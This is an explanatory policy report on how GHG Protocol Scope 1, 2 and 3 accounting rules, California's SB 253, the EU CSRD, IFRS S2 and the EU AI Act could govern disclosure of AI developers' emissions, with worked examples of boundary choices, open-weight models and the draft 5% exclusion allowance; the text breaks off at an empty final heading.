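# Scope 3 accounting rules as a model for compulsory disclosure of AI developers' emissions

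## How greenhouse-gas accounting decides who reports what

Greenhouse-gas accounting is the practice of measuring emissions of carbon dioxide and other warming gases and assigning them to companies, products or places. Most companies that measure their emissions this way follow the standards of GHG Protocol, a partnership of businesses, non-governmental organisations and governments that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development launched in 1998. The standards sort a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own sources, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products. Companies report all three in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that puts different gases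 on a common scale based on their warming effect.

Disclosure laws now rely heavily on these standards. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) reports that more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or have proposed adopting, an international climate-reporting standard that requires companies to follow the Corporate Standard. California's Senate Bill 253 requires emissions figures for all three scopes. A law requiring AI developers to disclose the emissions behind their models could use the same standards, but it would have to deal with the number of companies involved in a single model.

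Suppose a developer trains a model on rented machines and then charges customers to use it. A chip maker produced the accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A server maker mounted them in racks with memory and power supplies. A cloud provider bought the servers, installed them in another company's data centre, and sells computing time on them. A utility supplies the power, some of it from a gas plant. The developer does not own the gas plant, the building or the chips. Under the GHG Protocol's rules, several companies report the plant's carbon dioxide emissions, each under a different heading, and each company finds its heading in two steps.

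### Drawing the company's boundary

A company's inventory, its yearly account of its emissions, starts with the organisational boundary, the rule that decides which operations count as the company's own. This boundary is easy to draw for a firm that owns all its sites outright and runs them, but harder for joint ventures and rented equipment, where one company owns what another controls.

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (the Scope 3 Standard) offers three approaches to deciding how much of an operation's emissions a company counts as its own. Under equity share, a company counts a percentage of each operation's emissions equal to its ownership stake. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions of any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts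 all the emissions of any operation where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies. Under either control approach, a stake without control adds nothing to the company's Scope 1 emissions.

A hypothetical cheese factory burns gas and emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. A dairy owns 40% of it and runs it day to day. A food group owns the other 60% and has financial control.

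| Approach | The dairy reports | The food group reports |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 400 t in Scope 1 | 600 t in Scope 1 |
| Financial control | 400 t in Scope 3 | 1,000 t in Scope 1 |
| Operational control | 1,000 t in Scope 1 | 600 t in Scope 3 |

The Scope 3 entries are there because an owner without control still reports its share of the emissions, as an investment.

The factory emits the same 1,000 tonnes in every row, but its two owners can choose different rows. GHG Protocol lets each company choose its approach and asks it to use the same one across its three scopes. If the dairy picks operational control and the food group picks financial control, both report 1,000 tonnes in Scope 1, and their combined total is twice what the factory emits. If they swap approaches, both report the emissions in Scope 3 and nobody reports them in Scope 1. GHG Protocol designed the scopes so that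 no two companies would count the same emission in Scope 1, but this works only where companies draw their boundaries the same way.

Kasperzak, Kureljusic and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for Carbon Emissions*, describe the choice between operational control, financial control and equity share as an accounting option that significantly affects the emissions firms report. Operational control is the most common approach, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and it generally includes certain leased assets that the other two leave out. Much of the argument about rented data centres depends on this difference. Equity share is rare, used by 2% of the companies that publicly reported 2023 emissions data through CDP, a voluntary disclosure platform, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025).

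### Sorting emissions into scopes and categories

Once a company has set its boundary, it sorts its emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, which come from sources inside the boundary. Scopes 2 and 3 cover indirect emissions, which result from the company's activities but come from sources that belong to someone else. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys and consumes, and Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions. No tonne should appear twice within one company's inventory.

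Scope 3 has 15 categories. The first eight are upstream and cover what a company buys, while the other seven are downstream and cover what it sells or invests in. Each category has a minimum boundary, which defines the emissions a company must include; including others is optional. The table condenses the list in GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions*, where "cradle-to-gate" means from raw materials until the buyer receives the product.

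| Category | Must include | May include |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | All cradle-to-gate emissions | |
| 2. Capital goods (equipment, buildings, vehicles) | All cradle-to-gate emissions | |
| 3. Fuel- and energy-related activities | Extracting and delivering the fuels behind the company's energy; power lost in the grid | |
| 4. Upstream transport and distribution | Carriers' Scope 1 and 2 | Making vehicles and infrastructure |
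| 5. Waste from operations | Waste firms' Scope 1 and 2 | Transporting the waste |
| 6. Business travel | Carriers' Scope 1 and 2 | Making vehicles and infrastructure |
| 7. Employee commuting | Energy for the journeys | Working from home |
| 8. Upstream leased assets | Running the assets the company rents | Making or building them |
| 9. Downstream transport and distribution | Carriers' and retailers' Scope 1 and 2 | Making vehicles and infrastructure |
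| 10. Processing of sold products | Processors' Scope 1 and 2 | |
| 11. Use of sold products | Energy the products consume directly over their expected life | Energy they consume indirectly |
| 12. End-of-life treatment of sold products | Waste firms' Scope 1 and 2 | |
| 13. Downstream leased assets | Running the assets the company rents out | Making or building them |
| 14. Franchises | Franchisees' Scope 1 and 2 | Building the franchises |
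| 15. Investments | A proportional share of investees' Scope 1 and 2, and their Scope 3 where relevant | Some loans, managed funds and client services |

Minimum boundaries exist because supply chains have no natural end. An employee's flight burns fuel, but building the aircraft and smelting its aluminium also caused emissions. For business travel, the GHG Protocol requires companies to count emissions from the fuel and makes those from building the aircraft optional. For goods a company buys, the minimum extends back to the mine. So a company that buys a server must include the emissions from making it, while a company that rents the same server under category 8 may leave them out.

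The minimum boundaries are also less strict than the word "minimum" suggests, because a company may exclude an activity that falls inside one if it discloses and justifies the exclusion.

Some of the emissions in a company's annual inventory occur in other years. A car maker reports the emissions from the fuel that this year's cars will burn over their expected lives, and in the year a company buys equipment, it reports all the emissions from manufacturing that equipment.

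### Turning activity into tonnes

Companies rarely measure Scope 3 emissions directly. They calculate them:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are quantities such as kilowatt-hours consumed, kilometres travelled or money spent. The emission factor converts one unit of the activity into a mass of gas. For gases other than carbon dioxide, multiplying that mass by the gas's global warming potential converts it into CO2e.

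Estimates of training emissions depend heavily on the emission factor. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026), a review of the field, collects published estimates for two older language models of almost exactly the same size, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM. Training GPT-3 took about 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) and emitted about 552 tonnes, assuming an average US grid. Training BLOOM took 433 MWh and emitted 24.7 tonnes. That is roughly 0.43 tonnes per MWh for GPT-3 and 0.057 for BLOOM. GPT-3 used three times as much electricity, but its estimated emissions were 22 times as high because each MWh it used produced about seven and a half times as much carbon.

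GHG Protocol's Scope 2 Guidance of 2015 introduced dual reporting of emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based figure uses the contracts and certificates that the company has bought. An office that consumes 90 MWh on a grid emitting one tonne per MWh has location-based emissions of 90 tonnes. If it has bought wind-power certificates for all 90 MWh, its market-based figure is zero, even though its physical electricity supply is the same. The market-based method has no counterpart in Scope 1 or Scope 3 under the current standards, and GHG Protocol has yet to decide whether suppliers' market-based electricity figures can be used in Scope 3 calculations.

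The quality of the inputs varies widely. Primary data come from specific activities in the company's own supply chain, such as a supplier's meter readings. Secondary data are industry averages, financial figures and other stand-ins. Some calculations multiply the amount spent by the average emissions per unit of currency in the supplier's sector, so a company that pays half as much for the same server reports half the emissions. The GHG Protocol accepts secondary data but requires each company to report the percentage of emissions in each category that it calculated using data from suppliers or other partners.

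### Why several companies report the same tonne

The Scope 3 Standard includes a worked example of an electricity supply chain. A coal company emits 5 tonnes in mining coal and delivering it to a power plant. The plant burns the coal, emits 100 tonnes and generates 100 MWh. A utility buys all of the power, loses 10 MWh in its wires and delivers 90 MWh to a consumer. The four companies report as follows, in tonnes of CO2e:

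| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal company | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Power plant | 100 | 0 | 5 | 105 |
| Utility | 0 | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Consumer | 0 | 90 | 15 | 105 |

The four companies in the chain emit 105 tonnes between them. Each company reports a total of 105 tonnes, so the four totals add up to 420. Only the Scope 1 column adds up to the 105 tonnes emitted.

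GHG Protocol intended this repetition because the companies along a chain can cut the same emission in different ways. An electricity generator can switch to a cleaner fuel, while a consumer can use less power. If only the company that directly emitted a tonne counted it, no other company would have it on its books as something to reduce. Because of the repetition, GHG Protocol warns against adding companies' Scope 3 figures together to get a region's total. It also says it did not design the Scope 3 Standard for comparing companies with one another, since differences in method, size or structure can produce differences in the figures. The standard is meant for comparing a company's emissions over time, which makes it an awkward model for a law whose readers would want to compare AI developers.

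### A company's year and a product's life

A company inventory covers everything one firm does in one year. A product footprint covers one product from raw materials to disposal, however many companies and years that involves. GHG Protocol has a separate standard for product footprints, the *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard* of 2011.

Company inventories and product footprints draw on much of the same supplier data. In principle, the footprints of all a company's products, plus emissions from sources such as commuting and investments, should come close to the sum of its three scopes. But a company can complete its inventory without calculating a footprint for any single product.

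A footprint also depends far more on allocation, the division of a shared emission among the products, customers or years that caused it. A bakery can read its total gas use off the meter, but it needs a rule to divide that gas between rolls and cakes, and dividing by weight, oven time or sales value will give different results. An AI developer has the same problem with a server cluster that runs experiments for next year's model during the day and answers customers' requests at night.

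Bahi and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven phases. The first two are making the hardware and building and equipping the data centre. Emissions from these phases are embodied emissions, which occur before anyone uses the machines. Next come training and fine-tuning, which adapts the model with a smaller set of data. In the inference phase, the trained model answers requests. Agentic use is inference in long chains, where the model works through a task by calling on tools and other models. The last phase is disposal of the hardware. Using published data rather than their own measurements, Bahi and colleagues conclude that inference can use as much energy as training, or more, over a model's time in service. They also estimate that agentic work can take ten times the energy of a single answer, or far more.

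Their list has no separate phase for the experiments and failed runs that come before the final training run, which produces the weights (the learned numerical settings) of the released model. The model's development emissions come from this earlier work, together with data generation, the final run and later tuning. A company inventory includes the failed runs without any special rule, because somebody used the electricity whether or not the run succeeded. They are included in a footprint only if whoever prepares it decides that they belong to this model and not to the next one.

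For the rented machines, the owner of the gas-fired power plant reports the plant's emissions in Scope 1. The company whose reporting boundary includes the running servers reports its share of those emissions in Scope 2. The lease rules determine whether that company is the data-centre owner, the cloud provider or the developer. For everyone else in the chain, down to the customer who buys the finished service, the same emissions belong in Scope 3. Likewise, the gases that escape from a chip factory are Scope 1 emissions for the chip maker and Scope 3, category 2 emissions for the cloud provider that bought the servers.

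### The standards and their revision

GHG Protocol published the first edition of its Corporate Standard in 2001 and the current one in 2004. A company that follows only the Corporate Standard must report Scopes 1 and 2 but may choose which Scope 3 emissions to report, if any. The Scope 3 Standard, a 2011 supplement, requires companies to report the 15 categories of Scope 3 emissions if they adopt the standard or their government makes it mandatory.

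GHG Protocol is revising the whole set of standards. In September 2025 it agreed to develop them jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the July 2026 plan merges the Corporate Standard, the Scope 2 Guidance and the Scope 3 Standard into one text, with a new part on market instruments. GHG Protocol expects to release a draft for public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final version in the fourth quarter of 2028. Before it combined its process with ISO's, it had planned to consult on the Corporate Standard in mid-2026 and finish by the end of 2027.

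The working drafts would change several of the rules above. GHG Protocol proposes to abolish equity share, recommend financial control and keep operational control as an alternative. This would remove only the first row of the cheese-factory table. Scope 3 reporting would become compulsory under the Corporate Standard itself. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) would require companies to include at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions, report required and optional emissions separately, and break the figures down by type of data. A sixteenth category would cover activities that fit none of the current fifteen.

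All of this may change before publication, and *GHG Protocol ISO agreement*, by the accounting firm KPMG, advises companies to keep reporting under the current standards in the meantime. A disclosure law that refers to GHG Protocol's company standards will therefore rely on rules from 2004 and 2011 until late 2028 at the earliest.

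## The case for company-wide reporting under the scope rules

The simplest way to make AI developers disclose their emissions is to apply the existing rules for companies. A developer would report its Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions once a year, as a brewery or an airline does, and lawmakers would not have to create new accounting rules for AI.

Many large companies already report company-wide emissions. The California Air Resources Board's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulation Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) estimates that 72% of the companies SB 253 is expected to cover disclose Scopes 1 and 2, 49% disclose Scope 3 and 40% hire an outside firm to check their figures. The board, which writes the rules under SB 253, would accept checks under several established assurance standards, so the work would be familiar to audit firms. It estimates an average cost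 of less than $200,000 per company per year under a version of the rules that requires only five of the 15 Scope 3 categories. Private companies, which include several AI developers, are less prepared. They disclose Scopes 1 and 2 at about half the rate of public companies, and Scope 3 at about 40% of the public companies' rate.

A company total also includes emissions that product labels would leave out. Suppose that in one year a developer emits 10,000 tonnes on the final training run of a model it releases, 15,000 on experiments for that model, and 20,000 on a second model that it abandons. A label for the released model would show 10,000 tonnes if it covered only the final run, or 25,000 if it also covered the experiments. The abandoned model would have no label because it never reaches a customer. The company's inventory would include all 45,000 tonnes without anyone having to decide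 which experiment belonged to which model, and reassigning emissions from one model to another would not change the total.

Supporters also expect disclosure to change what companies do. The California Air Resources Board argues that investors need comparable data to price climate risks, and that companies find savings when they measure their emissions. It cites two 2019 studies, one by Jouvenot and Krueger and one by Downar and colleagues, as evidence that companies cut emissions after disclosure becomes compulsory. A federal appeals court credited studies that found cuts of about 7% to 8%, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). However, those cuts followed compulsory reporting of Scopes 1 and 2, while a developer that rents its computing may have most of its emissions in Scope 3.

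Ceres, a US non-profit that works with asset managers, pension funds and companies, campaigns for such laws and reaffirmed its support for California's on the day of the ruling. Some academic support comes from research on older disclosure laws. Ioannis Ioannou of London Business School and George Serafeim of Harvard Business School studied China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa after those countries made sustainability reporting compulsory. They found that companies disclosed more and became more likely to pay for outside checks. Their study covered sustainability reporting in general, not AI or Scope 3.

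### What a developer would report

A developer that uses the operational control approach might own and run one data centre, with gas turbines on site, and buy the rest of its computing as a service from a cloud provider. Under the current standards, its main entries would be as follows.

| Line | What the developer would enter | Required? | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Gas burned in its own turbines | Yes | Development and inference at its own data centre |
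| Scope 2 | Generating the power it buys for that data centre | Yes | Development and inference at its own data centre |
| Category 1 | Cloud computing, data labelling and other bought services | Yes | Development and inference on rented machines |
| Category 2 | Making the accelerators, servers and buildings it buys | Yes, all in the year of purchase | Manufacturing |
| Category 3 | Extracting and delivering fuels; power lost in the grid | Yes | Energy supply for development and inference at its own data centre |
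| Category 11 | Power that customers use to run its models on their own machines | Yes, if the product consumes energy directly | Inference by others |
| Category 15 | Its share of the emissions of companies and projects it finances | Yes for equity stakes and project finance; optional for general loans | Whatever the investee does, such as running a data centre |

The remaining categories cover matters such as flights, commuting and the disposal of old servers.

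Scopes 1 and 2 mix development with inference because a turbine or an electricity meter serves the whole site. The split between them depends on who runs the equipment. If a power company owned and operated the turbines and sold their output to the developer, the emissions from burning the gas would move from the developer's Scope 1 to its Scope 2. Category 3 adds emissions from before the fuel was burned, including methane that leaked from wells and pipelines.

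For rented machines, Category 1 covers the emissions that would fall under Scopes 1 and 2 at the developer's own site. It also covers data work, such as paying a contractor's staff to write and rate training examples. The table counts the cloud contract as a purchased service, but some rentals count as leased assets, which can put the same electricity in Category 8 or Scope 2.

Category 1 is less clear about the chips inside the rented machines. Its minimum boundary is "all upstream (cradle-to-gate) emissions" of the service, which seems to include making the provider's servers. But in its March 2026 update on the Scope 3 revisions, GHG Protocol treats the manufacture of equipment that suppliers use as currently optional, and its working group is considering whether to require it. Until that is settled, a developer that rents accelerators through a cloud service has grounds to leave out the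 emissions from making them, as it would under Category 8.

Companies count all Category 2 emissions in the year of purchase, so the figures can vary widely from year to year. If a developer bought 100,000 accelerators in 2027 and none in 2028, and making each one emitted a tonne, it would report 100,000 tonnes in 2027 and none in 2028, even if it trained models on them in both years. GHG Protocol accepts this variation and advises companies to explain unusual purchases.

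### Openly released weights

When customers send requests to a model that the developer hosts, emissions from the servers' electricity already count in the developer's Scope 2 or Category 1. Category 11, use of sold products, matters when customers run the model on their own machines. The GHG Protocol lists electronics, data centres and web-based software among the products that consume energy directly, and a company must report the emissions from their lifetime use. A model that a bank licenses and runs on its own servers fits that description well.

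Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, often free of charge. The rules still cover these models, because downstream emissions under the GHG Protocol include those from products distributed without payment. The developer would therefore have to estimate, in the year of release, how much electricity other people will use to run its model over all the years they run it. If 1,000 organisations each ran the model for two years on a server that draws 5 kilowatts, they would use 87,600 MWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, this would produce about 35,000 tonnes of emissions. The developer has no meter on any of those servers and may not know that most of them exist.

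The rules also let developers omit some emissions from intermediate products, which the GHG Protocol defines as products that need further processing, or inclusion in another product, before their final use. Open weights often fit this definition because other companies adapt them and build them into their own software. If the eventual uses are unknown and the developer cannot reasonably estimate the downstream emissions, it may leave those emissions out, provided it discloses and justifies the omission. The March 2026 draft keeps this exemption.

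GHG Protocol's draft also proposes to put licensing, including software licences, in the new Category 16, where reporting would be optional. Open weights usually come with a licence. So reporting the 35,000 tonnes could be required if the weights are a final product, excused if they are an intermediate product, or optional if the release counts as licensing. None of the existing text was written with model weights in mind, so lawmakers who want consistent reporting would have to specify which classification applies.

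The choice affects comparisons between developers. A company that keeps its weights private and hosts the model itself reports each year's inference emissions using electricity bills or its cloud provider's data. A company that releases its weights reports either a single forecast of many years' inference emissions or nothing.

### Stakes in other companies

Category 15 is mainly for banks and investment funds, but developers and their backers also hold stakes in one another and in data-centre ventures. If a developer rents computing from a data-centre company it partly owns, it should avoid counting the same emissions twice.

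The minimum that a backer of an AI developer must now report is a poor measure of the emissions it has helped finance. Suppose a technology company owns 25% of a developer whose emissions are 10,000 tonnes in Scopes 1 and 2 and a million tonnes in Scope 3, mostly from rented computing. The company must report 2,500 tonnes. GHG Protocol recommends, but does not require, that it also count its share of the developer's Scope 3 emissions where they are significant. The March 2026 draft would require the company to include them, which would raise its reported figure to 252,500 tonnes.

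### The draft 95% rule

The current Scope 3 Standard sets no numerical limit on the emissions a company may exclude, as long as it justifies the exclusion. GHG Protocol says some companies have used this rule to drop whole categories as insignificant, even when the emissions were part of their business model.

The March 2026 draft would cap omissions at 5% of required Scope 3 emissions. To show it is within the cap, a company would have to quantify the whole required total every year. It could use any method, including a rough screening that GHG Protocol calls hotspot analysis, and would not have to use its best data. It could omit a whole category, marking it with an "X", or omit part of one and state that the category contains exclusions. It could also skip trivial items such as paper clips without calculating their emissions, as long as they counted towards the 5%.

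Separating required from optional emissions would stop a company from raising or lowering its main figure by including items its competitors do not report. It would also keep optional emissions out of the total from which the 5% is calculated. The working group considered limits from 80% to 100% before 87% of its members backed the 95% rule.

Another proposed change would improve the figures for rented computing. Companies sometimes estimate a supplier's contribution as a share of the supplier's total emissions, for example in proportion to what they spent. GHG Protocol would allow this only when the supplier's business is homogeneous. Amazon delivers parcels as well as renting out servers, so a developer could not use a share of Amazon's company-wide emissions to represent the cloud computing it rents.

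A 5% allowance is still large when rented computing dominates. Consider a developer with a million tonnes of required Scope 3 emissions in a year:

| Source | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Inference on rented machines | 600,000 |
| Development on rented machines | 300,000 |
| Everything else | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 |
| Maximum exclusion (5%) | 50,000 |

On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, 50,000 tonnes corresponds to 125,000 MWh, or about 14 megawatts used continuously for a year. That would power about 10,000 accelerators if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If the final training run of the developer's newest model emitted 40,000 tonnes, the developer could leave out the entire run and still have 10,000 tonnes of its allowance left.

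The allowance also grows with the business. If inference emissions doubled to 1.2 million tonnes and nothing else changed, the total would be 1.6 million tonnes and the company could exclude up to 80,000, enough to leave out two such training runs.

If the developer owned the machines, the same 900,000 tonnes of computing emissions would fall mainly in Scope 2, where GHG Protocol has tentatively proposed a 1% limit on omissions. The developer could then omit 9,000 tonnes, compared with up to 50,000 tonnes if it rented the machines.

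The renter would have to disclose that Category 1 contained exclusions and justify them, and an auditor could object that leaving out a flagship training run conflicts with the general principles of relevance and completeness. But the draft's specific advice to include relevant emissions within the 5% is only a recommendation, and the draft neither requires nor recommends a breakdown of the omitted computing by project. Emissions from intermediate products with unknown uses would not count toward the 5%, so a developer could omit emissions from the use of its open weights and still exclude the full 5% elsewhere.

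### California's SB 253

SB 253 covers US-based companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. The law leaves out foreign parent companies such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. It also leaves out a US start-up that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training before its annual revenue passes $1 billion.

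The first reports, covering Scopes 1 and 2, were due on 10 November 2026, after the California Air Resources Board moved the deadline from 10 August. From 2027, companies must also obtain limited assurance for those two scopes, an independent review less thorough than a full audit. The statute also requires Scope 3 reports from 2027, but that requirement is on hold after the appeals court found it likely unconstitutional, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

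Even without the ruling, California would have started with only part of Scope 3. In July 2026 the California Air Resources Board proposed to begin with the five categories that companies report most often: purchased goods and services, fuel- and energy-related activities, waste, business travel and commuting. The other ten, which include capital goods, use of sold products and investments, would be voluntary at first.

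Under that choice, an AI developer would have had to report emissions from its employees' commuting but not from the manufacture of the accelerators it bought. Reporting emissions from the cloud services it bought would have been compulsory under Category 1, while reporting those from other people's use of its open weights would have been voluntary. The board chose the phase-in because the other categories need more data and cost more to report, but it would have postponed most of what Scope 3 adds for a developer that owns its hardware.

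The proposed rules also give companies considerable choice over method. A company could use any of the three approaches to setting its organisational boundary, including equity share, and could calculate Scope 3 emissions from spending alone, but would have to disclose these choices. Two developers could therefore follow the rules and still produce figures that are hard to compare, even though the board promises investors comparable data.

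### The EU directive and the international standard

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 requires companies to report on environmental and social matters. If climate change is material to the business, they must report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions and their significant Scope 3 categories. In December 2025 the EU institutions agreed to narrow the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual net turnover, starting with the 2027 financial year. A parent company outside the EU must report from the 2028 financial year if its group has more than €450 million of turnover in the EU and a subsidiary or branch there with more than €200 million.

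Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are far above those levels. Whether the directive covers OpenAI and Anthropic depends on their European sales and on which subsidiary or branch records them. It would apply to Mistral only if the company passed both the employee test and the turnover test, so a European developer can train large models for some time before it is covered.

IFRS S2 is a climate-reporting standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023 for financial years beginning in or after 2024. It requires companies to report emissions in all three scopes, measured under the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard unless a local regulator requires another method. Companies may omit Scope 3 in their first year. Like other financial reporting standards, it covers information that is material to investors.

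IFRS S2 has no revenue threshold and binds no company until a government or stock exchange adopts it. The California Air Resources Board counted 22 jurisdictions that had finalised rules based on the international standards by July 2026. Whether a developer must use IFRS S2 therefore depends on where the developer is based or listed. Hong Kong's stock exchange, for example, based its climate rules on the standard, and they apply to Tencent, which develops the Hunyuan models. The United States has not adopted the standard. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote its own climate disclosure rules in 2024, never enforced them, and proposed in June 2026 to repeal them.

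Most of the programmes that the California board reviewed let a company either report Scope 3 figures or explain why it has none. Under such a programme, a developer could leave the emissions from its rented computing out of its report without breaking any rule.

### No separate line for AI

Neither the standards nor these laws require a company to separately report emissions from AI or from any one model. The GHG Protocol divides emissions by where they arise in relation to the company, so electricity used for a training run is counted in the same category as electricity used to store photographs.

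A large technology company's total emissions can hide large changes in its AI emissions. Suppose a company emits 10 million tonnes a year, of which AI accounts for one million. The next year its AI emissions double, while cleaner deliveries and offices cut emissions by one million tonnes. The reported total would still be 10 million, so a reader would see no increase even though the company had reported correctly.

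A company-wide total is more informative about AI when the company does little else, since nearly all its emissions come from building or running models. Even then, the total does not separate development from inference. It could rise because the developer trained a much larger model, or only because more customers used the old one.

The GHG Protocol recommends that companies break down their Scope 3 figures by business unit, facility or type of activity where this makes the figures more useful. A developer could publish a separate figure for AI, or for AI development alone, but the standard doesn't require either.

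## The case for a separate figure for each model

Supporters of model-level reporting argue that customers and regulators make decisions about particular models, and that they can't use a company-wide total to find out which model causes more emissions when it runs. For example, an insurer comparing two models from the same developer to summarise its claims files would see the same company-wide figure for both.

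Models can differ greatly in how much energy they use for the same task. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) reports results from AI Energy Score, which tests models on standard tasks using identical hardware. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, used 30 times as much energy on average as models without that ability. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the base models they came from. If the insurer summarises ten million files a year at 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) each, it uses 3 MWh, whereas a model that needs 30 times as much energy would use 90 MWh.

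The insurer may also need the figure for its own Scope 3 report, where AI services count as purchased services. Without data on the model, it might have to estimate the emissions from its spending. The scope rules therefore give customers a reason to seek model-level figures but do not require developers to supply them.

A regulator would need the same data to set efficiency limits or to put energy labels on models, as the EU does with refrigerators. Ebert and colleagues cite studies in which energy labels led people to buy more efficient appliances. That evidence may not apply well to AI, because the owner of a refrigerator pays for its electricity, while most customers of an AI service see only the developer's price.

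### What the EU AI Act requires

Ebert and colleagues surveyed eleven jurisdictions and found that only the EU has binding rules on disclosing the energy use of AI models. Most of the others regulate data centres or large energy users in general. China sets efficiency standards for data centres but does not require public reporting, and Japan requires large energy users to report their consumption. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries do not have to include energy use.

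Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers that don't know the consumption may estimate it from the computing resources they used.

The Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based, and it has no revenue threshold. It can therefore cover DeepSeek or a start-up with few sales, neither of which has to report under California's SB 253. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk". That category mainly covers models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

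A voluntary code supplies the detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which providers can complete to show that they comply. Most major AI companies have signed the code, according to Ebert and colleagues, though a provider may leave it and demonstrate compliance another way. These are the form's main entries on energy and hardware:

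| Entry | What the provider records | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | Measured or estimated MWh, to at least two significant figures | AI Office and national authorities |
| Computation used for inference | Floating-point operations for a test task that the provider describes | AI Office and national authorities |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, such as 400,000 days on one type of chip | AI Office; national authorities see only a range of months |
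| Hardware needed to run the model | A short description | Companies that build the model into their products |

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, receives the restricted entries only if it requests them. Each request must state a legal basis and cover only what the office strictly needs, and officials must keep the information confidential. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it.

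The insurer therefore gains very little from the EU rule. The Act requires a figure for each model but does not give the people who choose between models access to it. Even a software company that builds its product on the model has no right under the form to see the energy figures.

The form also treats training and inference differently. Its drafters read "energy consumption of the model" as covering both, but for inference they ask for the amount of computation, because the energy used also depends on the hardware and the data centre. To convert that amount into watt-hours, a reader would need to know how efficiently a particular chip runs the model. Ebert and colleagues doubt that the Act provides a basis for even this request, since the energy provision appears in a list about the model's development. A provider could argue that the law doesn't cover inference and leave that entry blank.

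### When a supplier withholds the data

A developer that rents its machines may not have access to their electricity meters. If it can't estimate its training energy because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information, it can enter "N/A" on the form and state what type of information it lacks. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group that develops standards for measuring software emissions, calls this a loophole in *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026).

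Developers should rarely need the exemption, because a rough estimate requires only the type of chip and the hours of use. The form's own example of training time is 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 days on H100s. These chips draw up to about 0.4 and 0.7 kilowatts respectively, so at full power they would use:

(400,000 × 24 × 0.4) + (200,000 × 24 × 0.7) = 7,200,000 kWh, or 7,200 MWh

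This figure covers only the chips. Including the rest of each server and the cooling would raise it, while accounting for time spent below full power would lower it. But a cloud customer usually knows which chips it rented and for how long, which is enough for a rough estimate. The exemption makes more sense for a developer that buys training as a finished service and never learns what equipment the supplier used.

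### Enforcement in 2026

Providers have had to keep this documentation since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

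The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

The Commission still has no standard method for calculating the energy figure. It could adopt one through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, but until then each provider describes its own method on the form. In spring 2026 the Commission consulted companies for a study on measuring AI energy use and emissions. The consultation ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). It covered training and inference, and the Commission asked whether companies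 could obtain data on computation, electricity and hardware. The Commission will use the results in a measurement framework and possibly a public energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

Outside pressure also came from Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 8 October she closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption, and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

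### Bringing inference and the public back in

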